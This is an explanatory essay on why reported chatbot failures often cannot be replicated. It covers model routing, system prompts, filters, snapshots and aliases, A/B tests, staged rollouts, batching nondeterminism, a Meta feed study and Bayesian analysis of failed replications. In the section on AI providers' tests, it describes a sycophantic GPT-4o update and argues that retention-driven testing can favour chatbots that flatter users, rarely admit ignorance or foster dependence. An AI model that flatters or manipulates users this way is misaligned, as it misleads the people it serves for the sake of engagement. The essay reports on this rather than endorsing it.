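# Staged Rollouts, Silent Updates and the Independent Replication of AI Failures

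## What do people reach when they open a chatbot?

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots, online services that answer questions with text from a large language model. The company that runs a chatbot, its *provider*, keeps the model on servers and can change it or the software around it at any time. When a researcher or journalist reports that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, others usually try to confirm the report by typing in the same words. An attempt by someone else to reproduce a reported finding is called a *replication*. People who attempt one this way assume that everyone who types the same words under the same product name reaches the same system.

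People who open the same chatbot often reach different systems. Suppose two people ask it on the same evening, word for word, how to get through a ten-day fast. One gets a day-by-day plan with no warning, while the other gets advice to see a doctor first. One of them might pay for a subscription and so get another model. One might have mentioned an eating disorder months ago, and the service kept a note of it. They might live in different countries, or the provider might be testing a new version on some users. A new safety filter might have reached only one account so far. Or nothing might have differed, since the same system can by chance answer the same question in two ways.

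As Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, a public model name leads to a service that is assembled only when a request arrives. The *deployed system* is everything that shapes the answer: the model, the instructions and filters around it, the tools it can use, the settings and the serving software. A *configuration* is the particular state of all those parts when the system served a given request.

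### From the app to the answer

A request typically passes through these parts in roughly the following order, though providers arrange them differently and a filter can send it back to another model.

People who open a chatbot usually reach the *chat app*, the consumer product on the web or a phone. Other companies' software calls a model through the *API* (application programming interface), where the same name can mean something different. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, the name referred to a group of models and a router in ChatGPT, while developers using the API picked one of three model sizes themselves (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*). A name can also cover different versions within a single product. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to the model for ordinary chats only. From 6 August 2026, the name GPT‑5.6 Sol therefore covered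 both the updated version in those chats and the unchanged version in Work and Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and programming.

What people reach also depends on their account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, while many paying users can choose the newer GPT-6. Memory, which carries facts from old conversations into new ones, is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Memory doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training; the software only adds remembered text to the model's input. OpenAI also applies extra protections to users it believes are under 18, so an adult researcher who retypes a teenager's prompt may not encounter the same safeguards.

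A *router* is software that decides which model or setting handles each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described one that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, so the same question could go to a different model a month later. Many users found it opaque, and by March 2026 automatic switching had become optional, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Some routing still follows simpler rules. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro automatically gets GPT-5.6 Thinking instead.

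The provider then puts a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions about tone, facts and conduct, ahead of the user's words. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps and revises them from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the page for Claude Haiku 4.5 lists two prompts under the same model name, one from October 2025 and an updated one from January 2026.

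An input filter screens the request before the model answers. In Claude's apps, a suspect request either goes to a less capable model or gets no answer, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. In the API, developers receive a refusal and have to set up the retry with another model themselves, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The same request may therefore get a weaker model's answer in the app and a refusal in the API. Filters also change faster than models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an adjustment that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests, but the model was still called Claude Fable 5.

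The model itself produces text only after this. Much of a product lies outside the model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has additional safety measures and is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 is available without those measures only to approved organisations.

While answering, the model may call *tools*, such as a web search or a calculator, or use *retrieval*, which looks up relevant text in documents and adds it to the prompt. Two people can get different answers from identical weights if their searches return different pages. The time of day can also affect the answer. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a better sense of the user's local time in August 2026.

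An output filter comes last and can stop an answer partway. Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, bills requests that a filter blocks before the model starts differently from answers that it cuts off midway. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that providers generally do not document such filters, and that users cannot predict how a filter will alter the text.

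Each of these layers can change while the product's name stays the same. Whether the model can change without its own name changing depends on what kind of model name the user has.

### Snapshots, aliases and releases

A *snapshot* is a dated or numbered model version that the provider intends to keep fixed. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at new versions. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated version. But claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it has no date, so the form of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias whose underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated", according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists changes to that snapshot on 24 June and 7 October 2026. A test through chat-latest on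 6 October and a repeat on 8 October would therefore have used different snapshots.

A snapshot keeps less of the system constant than researchers might hope. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights behind a model ID, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells developers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, such a change is the most likely cause.

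Changes reach users in several ways, and the differences matter to anyone trying to repeat a result.

- In an *A/B test*, the provider gives randomly chosen groups different versions and compares the results. Half the users might get a system prompt that asks for shorter answers, for example, while the other half keep the old one.
- In a *staged rollout*, the provider releases a change to a growing share of users. OpenAI did this with GPT-6, and its help page tells people who cannot find the model in their menu that it may not have reached their account.
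- A *regional release* is a rollout by place. When OpenAI launched Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to a user's activity in other programs, on 13 August 2026, people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland could not use it. A week later some of them could.
- A *silent update* is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, count undisclosed changes to a safety classifier or to routing, even where the weights stay the same. A provider that quietly tightened its filter for questions about fasting would have made one.

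Anthropic's biology update was not silent by that definition, because the company announced it with a date and a model name. But someone who saw only the name "Claude Fable 5" in a test report would not know which filter was running.

### Why one configuration can give two answers

A language model builds its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score ℓ for each candidate token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

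$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. A high *temperature*, *T*, makes the probabilities more even. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Some APIs let developers set the temperature, but providers do not generally disclose how their systems choose tokens, as Michaelov and colleagues note.

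This randomness extends to refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four openly available models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five *seeds* (the starting numbers for the random draws). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusal, partial help and full compliance. Responses were least consistent where the rule is unclear, with 89% of the copyright requests drawing mixed responses, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. These were small models without a commercial product's filters, so the percentages do not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. Still, the results suggest that a single try is weak evidence, whether the model refuses or complies.

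Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the text still varies. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

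The cause is that a server processes several users' requests together, in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so the order can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Inside a language model the differences are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. When He and colleagues used software that adds in the same order regardless of batch size, they got 1,000 identical texts.

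In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared one small model's output when it processed a request alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and at each of those steps the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. These rare changes add up over a long answer. On a set of mathematics problems, 53.8% of outputs differed somewhere between the two conditions before the researchers retrained the model to reduce the effect.

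Most such differences are only in wording. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for changes in refusal at temperature zero. By an automatic scorer's count, batching changed 0.51% of safety labels on three small models. Kadadekar then read 63 suspect cases by hand and judged that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Batching could have produced the two answers about fasting, but ordinary sampling or a difference in configuration is much more likely.

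Providers could remove the batching effect, but responses would be slower. In the Thinking Machines test, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 55 with the first fixed-order version and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on a method with less overhead, suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic serving is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

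### Repeating a test and testing a later system

Someone checking a report may want to know whether the same configuration gives the harmful answer again. Testing that requires the original configuration and enough repeated tries to allow for chance. The checker may instead want to know whether the chatbot people use today still gives that answer. In that case they should test today's system, and a clean result is good news about that system but does not refute the original report.

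Suppose a user complained on 6 August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had passed a harmless question about lab results to a weaker model. A reporter who tried the question on 8 August might well have seen no switch, even if the complaint was accurate and the test sound, because Anthropic had changed the filter in between. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero would not have helped. As Abraham and Bucknall stress, these settings reduce variation within one snapshot but do not keep that snapshot in service. The reporter would have needed *reference stability*, which means that a name leads to the same configuration for all the times, places and users a claim covers.

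### Why providers release changes by stages

Providers have good reasons to serve different versions at once. About a billion people use ChatGPT every week, by OpenAI's count, and a fault that appears in one conversation in a million can easily escape testing before release. If the provider first gives the change to 1% of users, or ten million people, the fault will probably surface there, and the provider can withdraw the change before the other 990 million encounter it. Providers also need to be able to fix faults quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, then rolled it back within four days. A rule that froze every deployed system for the convenience of researchers would have kept that version in front of users for longer. Ristea and Mavroudis, who want far more stable references, accept that most such changes are ordinary maintenance, safety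 work or management of server capacity and need not involve deception.

A provider can release a change to 1% of accounts and still show those accounts a version number. Without that number, people outside the company have more difficulty reproducing a failure, and staged access adds to the difficulty. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with extra monitoring that could pause or stop a conversation, and planned wider access over the following days. If someone at one of those organisations had reported a harmful answer that afternoon, a journalist with an ordinary account could not have put the same question to the same model.

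## How do web companies test changes on live users?

Search engines, online shops and social networks were serving many versions of one product at once years before ChatGPT appeared. Large companies run tens of thousands of A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi, Boisseranc and colleagues (2026). Thirteen organisations that met in 2018 to compare methods had together tested more than 100,000 changes in the previous year, an average of more than 7,600 each.

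Some of these tests concern the colour of a button, while others involve more substantial changes. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) explains that Google evaluates almost every change that might affect what users experience, including new machine-learning algorithms for choosing and ranking content.

### From a user ID to a version

A company running an A/B test has to pick users at random and then give each of them the same version on every later visit. It could keep a list, but with hundreds of millions of users it is easier to calculate the assignment afresh each time. Every user has some kind of ID, which belongs either to an account or to a *cookie*, a small file that a website stores in the browser. The software joins the ID to the name of the experiment and feeds both into a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a number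 that looks random. It divides that number by, say, 1,000 and keeps the remainder, which is the user's *bucket*:

$$\text{bucket} = \text{hash}(\text{user ID},\ \text{experiment name}) \bmod 1000$$

If the hash comes to 7,305,417, the user is in bucket 417. The company might then give buckets 0 to 9, which hold about 1% of users, a new way of ranking search results. It might keep the old ranking for buckets 990 to 999 and use them as the control group, comparing their users' behaviour with that of the first group. Everyone else also keeps the old ranking but does not count in the comparison.

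The same ID always produces the same hash, so it stays in the same arm. A tester who tries a prompt fifty times from one account therefore sees only one arm. Opening a second account, or on some sites just clearing a cookie, gives the tester a new ID and perhaps a different arm, but reaching an arm with few users this way could take many accounts.

If the results look good, the company *ramps* the change by widening the range of buckets, perhaps from 0–9 to 0–49, then 0–199 and finally 0–999. Users who already have the new version keep it. A user in bucket 150 gets it at the third stage, perhaps a week or two after the first users did. If the results look bad, the company sets the range back to nothing. A version that 1% of users had for three days may then be gone for good, and someone who reported a strange answer from it could not reproduce that answer, even from the same account.

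Some companies also keep a *holdout group*, a small share of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. The company uses this group to measure slow effects, such as whether people tire of a feature. A few users may therefore still lack a change after the company has announced that the rollout is complete.

Some experiments assign machines, rather than users, to the experimental and control groups. Google Cloud describes experiments of this kind on Google's infrastructure. A typical one uses 1% of the fleet for its two groups, and the change then spreads to the remaining machines in waves. Engineers use this method for low-level software, such as the program that allots jobs to machines, which they cannot evaluate well through one application at a time. Such changes normally leave a web page looking the same, but a chatbot's wording is more sensitive to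 them, as the effect of batch size shows. When an experiment assigns machines, two requests from the same user a minute apart can also fall into different groups.

### Two hundred experiments at once

If each user could take part in only one experiment, a company running 200 experiments would have half a percent of its users for each. Tang and colleagues at Google avoid this by sorting the product's settings into *layers*. One layer might hold the settings for colours and fonts, another those for ranking, and a third those for advertisements. A user can be in experiments in every layer at once, but in at most one per layer. The hash includes the layer's name, so a user's bucket in one layer is unrelated to their bucket in another. Experiments that might clash go into the same layer, so that no user gets dark blue text from one team's experiment and a dark blue background from another's.

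The number of possible versions is the product of the numbers of arms. Ten layers with a two-arm experiment in each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024 versions. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (2013) that Bing, the company's search engine, had more than 200 experiments running on any given day, and they put the number of possible versions of Bing at about 30 billion. One gets that figure by supposing that a visit falls into fifteen experiments with five arms each:

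$$5^{15} = 30{,}517{,}578{,}125$$

Bing had 30 billion possible versions, too many to check before release, so Microsoft's engineers relied on automatic alerts to detect when a measurement worsened on the live site.

The chance that two users have the same version depends on how the company splits its users. If it runs ten experiments that each split users evenly between two versions, two randomly chosen people match in all ten once in 1,024 pairs. Matches are much more common when one group is small. If the new version goes to only 1% of users, two people get the same version with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. They match across ten such experiments 82% of the time, but across 200 only about 2% of the time.

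Most of the differences would not matter to someone checking a particular report. A test of button colours, for example, cannot change what a chatbot advises about fasting. But outsiders rarely have a list of the running experiments, so they cannot tell which ones matter.

The software engineer Dan McKinley argues that a site should not announce the details of active experiments, because users who dislike a change and know about the test can behave in ways that distort the result. He adds that writing announcements takes work, which is wasted if the change fails. Both points seem right while a test is running, but they are weak objections to publishing a dated record after it ends. That would usually be soon enough for someone investigating last month's chatbot answer.

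### Measuring experiments from outside

Some websites have accidentally exposed their experiments. Many smaller companies rent testing software from firms such as Optimizely, whose code runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it by opening the page's source. Reisman, in *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild*, described a Princeton crawl of the 100,000 most popular websites in January 2016. It found Optimizely on 3,306 of them, and the scripts listed the experiments and the audiences for each. Jiang, Martin and Wilson returned to the subject in 2019 in *Who's the Guinea Pig?*. Public records of what companies tried are less common, though *Datasets for Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) points to one large example, an archive of 32,487 experiments from the American media site Upworthy.

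Researchers cannot detect A/B tests by reading a page's script if the company assigns users to test groups on its own servers, as Google does. In autumn 2012, Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues tried to measure how far Google tailored its search results to the individual (*Measuring Personalization of Web Search*). Two people can get different results for the same search because Google has different information about them, but also because Google updated its index between the two searches, because the searches reached data centres with slightly different copies of the index, or because one person was in an A/B test.

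The researchers controlled for each of these other causes separately. Their scripts sent each query from every account at the same moment and directed all the traffic to a single Google address. Except when testing location, they gave the accounts neighbouring internet addresses so that Google would place them all in the same area. The scripts loaded the ordinary web page because earlier work had shown that search APIs sometimes return different results. They also waited 11 minutes between queries because one search could affect the results of the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google added results about shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

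They had no way to switch off Google's A/B tests, so they measured the noise instead. In each experiment they ran two accounts with the same profile, which did the same things at the same time. Any difference between these twins had to come from something other than the profile. The researchers called the twins' rate of disagreement the noise floor and counted as personalisation only what rose above it:

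$$\text{personalisation} = P(\text{user} \neq \text{control}) - P(\text{control} \neq \text{control})$$

To apply this to real people, the researchers paid 200 users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, $2 each to run 80 searches through their own server. For each search, the server ran the same query from two fresh accounts, which served as controls. On average, a real user's result differed from a control's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two controls differed from each other. The true figure was probably higher, because Google turned off some personalisation for the unencrypted connection that the method needed.

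The team then built accounts that differed in a single feature and ran 120 queries a day from each for a week. Only login status and the location of the user's internet address had a measurable effect. Gender, age, browser, operating system and a week of artificial search history made no difference above the noise. Without the twins, someone comparing a "male" with a "female" account would have seen different results and could easily have attributed them to gender.

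Location also nearly misled the researchers. They had rented 22 machines in Amazon's Virginia data centre, but Google gave nine of them results for Britain, apparently because a database listed their IP addresses under the wrong country. A tester who uses a rented American server to check an American user's report can't be sure that the service will treat the connection as American.

Hannak and colleagues treated A/B tests as noise to subtract, but for a person checking a report of a harmful answer, such a test may be the explanation. Twin accounts that keep behaving differently would show that something besides the user's profile varies. Twins that behave the same are weaker evidence, because if the faulty arm holds 1% of users, a pair is split between the faulty arm and the rest only about 2% of the time.

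### Meta changed the feed during a study of the feed

Hannak and colleagues worked without Google's help. Researchers who cooperate with the company get much better data, but a change in the system under test still affected the best-known study of this kind.

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let academics run experiments on consenting users. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the text.

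In an experiment published in *Science* in July 2023, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested Facebook's news feed, which normally uses an algorithm to choose which posts a user sees first. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept the algorithm. Some critics of social media had proposed this switch as a cure for polarisation, and one of the researchers' hypotheses was that it would reduce polarisation over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

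According to Thorp and Vinson's summary for *Science*, *Context matters in social media* (2024), people with the chronological feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change substantially. UT Austin reported that the chronological feed contained less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends, but also more political content and more untrustworthy content. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Many readers took the study as good news about the algorithm, and the paper itself concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarisation.

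But the control group was not using the usual algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. The critics then examined a separate dataset that Meta had shared with researchers, which records how often users viewed links to news sites. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined.

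A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1, a gap of about 41%. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic figure by 24% for the whole experiment and left the chronological feed alone, the ordinary algorithm's figure would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, and the gap only 22%. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days had passed by 3 November, and if the cut applied only after that date, the gap would have been about 32%.

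The ordinary algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed under either assumption, but its advantage is much smaller than the published one. The calculation is not conclusive, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes may not have caused all of the fall that coincided with them. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the effect. They conclude only that a considerable portion of the reported difference may come from the temporary changes.

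The finding about attitudes has a related problem, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with one that Meta had deliberately made calmer. The two groups ended up with similar views. This is a sound result about those two feeds in those three months, but much weaker evidence about how the ordinary algorithm affects people's politics in an ordinary year.

Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study, and both the company and its academic partners said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Holden Thorp, the editor in chief of *Science*, decided that the paper didn't need a correction, but he published the criticism with an editorial so that readers of the paper would know about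 the concerns. Guess and colleagues had also acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

These replies do not answer the main criticism. Bagchi and colleagues had said that the comparison condition changed partway through and that readers were not told; they had not accused Meta of writing the conclusions. If Meta did inform the researchers, the omission is harder to explain. The argument continued after 2024, and *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, maintains that none of the collaboration's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

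The researchers had preregistered their experiment, recording its design beforehand so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. Meta had no similar duty for its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still does not know the exact timing or effect of most of the 63 changes. A three-month study of a chatbot's default behaviour would have the same weakness if the provider changed the default in the second month. An outside team would have no second dataset in which to look for the change.

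### AI providers run the same kinds of tests

In its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests had seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. In September 2025 OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that sells A/B testing software, and made its founder chief technology officer for applications. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 follows the familiar pattern of ramping.

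Anthropic also tests changes on live users. In April 2026, some visitors to its pricing page saw the $20-a-month Pro plan listed without the programming tool Claude Code, while others saw the tool included. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of growth attributed the difference to a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. If someone had posted a screenshot of the page without Claude Code, many people would honestly have said they could not reproduce it. Experiments can also confuse the company's own staff. Later that month, it emerged that two experiments had helped to hide a Claude Code bug from Anthropic's engineers.

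The tests also affect how chatbots develop. A provider gives a proposed update to some users and releases it to everyone if the measurements improve. If one of those measurements is *retention*, the share of users who come back, the provider keeps updates that bring people back and discards the others. The process resembles natural selection, with updates as the mutations, and nobody has to intend the result.

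A company that measures only retention can't distinguish real improvements to a chatbot from other changes that keep users. Useful answers bring people back, but so can flattery, or ending each reply with a question to prolong the conversation. A chatbot that admits less often that it doesn't know something may lose fewer users to a competitor, and one that lets a lonely user treat it as a close friend may lose even fewer.

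The strength of this effect is uncertain. Each test gives the provider roughly one yes-or-no answer about one update, which is very little information compared with the enormous number of scored responses used to train a model. Providers also look at other measurements and can reject an update that does well on retention. Outsiders mostly do not know which measurement providers base their decisions on, although OpenAI has tracked hourly retention when looking for faults in Codex. The GPT-4o episode is the best evidence of a real danger, since users' approval in an A/B test counted in favour of an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. However, that episode involved approval rather than retention, and a single case is weak evidence of how often such updates are released.

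### Where chatbots differ from web pages

The twin-account method depends on identical accounts getting nearly identical pages, and Google's results in 2012 were close enough. A chatbot samples its answers, so it will often give twin accounts different texts. The noise floor for an exact comparison is therefore close to 100%, which hides any real difference. A tester has to compare something coarser, such as how often each account gets a dangerous answer over many tries, and that requires far more data.

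Web experiments also tend to change one thing in one place. Testing a new checkout button doesn't change the search results on the same site. A sentence in a system prompt goes into every request and can affect tasks it wasn't meant to change. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. Nolan reports that the company found this measurably hurt code quality and removed the line four days later. The API was unaffected, so a developer who tried to confirm the complaints there would have found nothing wrong. The layers that keep web experiments apart give less protection for system prompts, because two instructions about different subjects still end up in the same prompt and can affect the same answer.

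Past use also affects a chatbot's answers for longer than it affects search results. Hannak and colleagues could clear the influence of an earlier search by waiting 11 minutes, but waiting does not clear a chatbot's memory. A tester can rule out memory by opening a new account, but that account gets a new ID and so may be placed in different arms of the company's experiments.

Web companies' measurements catch some faults better than others. If a new checkout page breaks, sales fall within minutes and trigger an alert. But if a new chatbot version gives a dangerous fasting plan to someone who wanted one, the user may be pleased, come back the next day and be counted as a success. The first sign of trouble may then be a report from outside the company, and the test may have ended by the time anyone tries to confirm it.

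## What does a failed replication show?

When a checker enters a reported prompt and gets a harmless answer, the result has several possible explanations. The report may be false. The checker may have used a different method, such as starting a fresh conversation when the original exchange ran for an hour. The checker may have reached a different system. Or the fault may still be there, and the checker got a good answer by chance.

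People who report faults in ordinary software can usually rule out a different system as the reason a replication failed. Public records of security flaws list the affected versions, and anyone can install one and test it. But users often can't install a chatbot themselves, and the version that failed may no longer be available.

### From a name to a configuration

Ristea and Mavroudis define what is missing. A *resolution* is a mapping that takes a name and returns a configuration:

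$$r : \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of names and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of possible configurations. The symbol ⊥ stands for a name that leads nowhere, which is what happens when a provider retires a model. The result can depend on who asks, when and where, so $r(i;c)$ is the configuration that the name *i* reaches in the circumstances *c*. A name has reference stability over a context *C*, such as all British users in March, if every request in that context reaches the same configuration *s*:

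$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

A claim about a system is *bound* if the system's name is stable over the context in which people will use the claim and can still be traced to a configuration. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. An unbound claim may be true of the system someone tested, but later readers can't identify that system from its name.

Someone who reports that a chatbot wrote a ten-day fasting plan with no warning is claiming both that some configuration of the chatbot wrote the plan and that other people who open the chatbot will get that configuration. If the fault was in an A/B test on 1% of accounts, the first claim is true and the second is false. The reporter could limit the report to "my account on Tuesday evening", but then nobody else could check it.

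Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. Whether a difference is material depends on the claim. A new biology filter probably doesn't affect a report about fasting, but a new sentence about health advice in the system prompt might. The checker usually can't see either change.

They argue that if the name is stable, a failed replication shows that the original claim was wrong or that the methods differed. Chance should be added as a third explanation, since chatbots sample their answers. If the name is unstable, they write that this inference "collapses", because the checker cannot distinguish those explanations from a change in the system. That seems slightly too strong, because a failed replication still counts against the original report, though by less, and one can calculate how much less.

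### How far belief should fall

Suppose a checker starts out 70% confident that the fasting report is true. If it is true and the system has not changed, the replication fails 10% of the time. If it is false, the replication fails 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the checker's confidence after a failure:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.10}{0.7 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.20$$

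So a believer becomes a sceptic after one failed attempt. Now suppose that, if the report is true, there is a 60% chance that the checker reached a system without the fault, where the attempt fails 95% of the time. The chance of failure given a true report is then much higher:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{true}) = 0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.61$$

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.61}{0.7 \times 0.61 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.60$$

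The same failure now lowers the checker's confidence only from 0.70 to 0.60. A successful replication is still strong evidence. It has a 39% chance if the report is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so it raises confidence to about 0.95. A change of system can easily hide a real fault, but it seldom produces the fault described in a false report.

| Chance of having reached a system without the fault | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
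|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.86 |

All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. The 10% figure assumes the checker tries often enough. If the fault appears in 30% of conversations, the checker needs seven tries to have at least a 90% chance of seeing it, and if it appears in 5%, the checker needs 45. The 95% figure allows for a forged screenshot of a fault that the system does occasionally have. The calculation also assumes the checker copied the method correctly.

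The 60% is the hardest to estimate, and it probably goes up when a report is true and well publicised. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, has reported biases to AI companies. Its post *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* says that companies sometimes fixed a consistent bias within minutes or hours of hearing about it. Other people then could not reproduce the bias and took it for a random one-off. The post gives no counts and names no models, so it doesn't show how common this is. But the mechanism is plausible, and it means that the reports a provider takes most seriously can be the ones that outsiders fail to confirm.

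It also means that many failed replications can be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Suppose ten people try the fasting prompt the day after the report. If the provider has already fixed the fault for everyone, all ten reach the repaired system. With the same numbers as before and a 60% chance of such a fix, ten failed replications lower confidence to 0.58, compared with 0.60 after one. Treating the ten as independent would lower it to about 0.03. A thread of "works fine for me" replies is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, unless some of those people tried the prompt before the provider could have acted.

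### Repeating published research

Academic papers usually describe their methods in more detail than social media posts do, but other researchers still have trouble repeating their experiments. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of those 18 could be run. The researchers repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figure fell inside the range that covered 95% of their results. They reproduced two of the five studies partially and none fully.

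The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between programming languages, which originally reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully. In the new runs, it translated 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper had not said which dated version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose gpt-4-0613. They also had to build their own environment for running the translated programs. The original study may have used a better version, the two environments may have differed, or someone may have made a mistake. The published record doesn't show which, so the claim is what Ristea and Mavroudis call "unbound".

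In another study the conclusion itself changed. The original authors had found that adding certain information about a program to the prompt helped models summarise code. With a later version of GPT-3.5, the method still helped slightly for Java but made summaries worse for Python and PHP.

Chance alone can also make a replication appear to fail. One of the two partially reproduced studies had used GPT-3.5 to find security holes in code. Over 30 runs with the same snapshot and settings, one configuration's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82%, compared with the published 75.2%. A replicator who could afford only one run could have reported either a success or a clear failure.

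Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with silent updates. Among the 18 papers that had looked complete, six had missing files and six had problems with the versions of other software. Retired models affected five. The sample is narrow, covering only one provider and two conferences, and the authors picked the papers from one conference because their files had earned a quality badge. So the study is good evidence that replication often fails for ordinary reasons such as missing files, but weaker evidence of how often a changed model is the cause.

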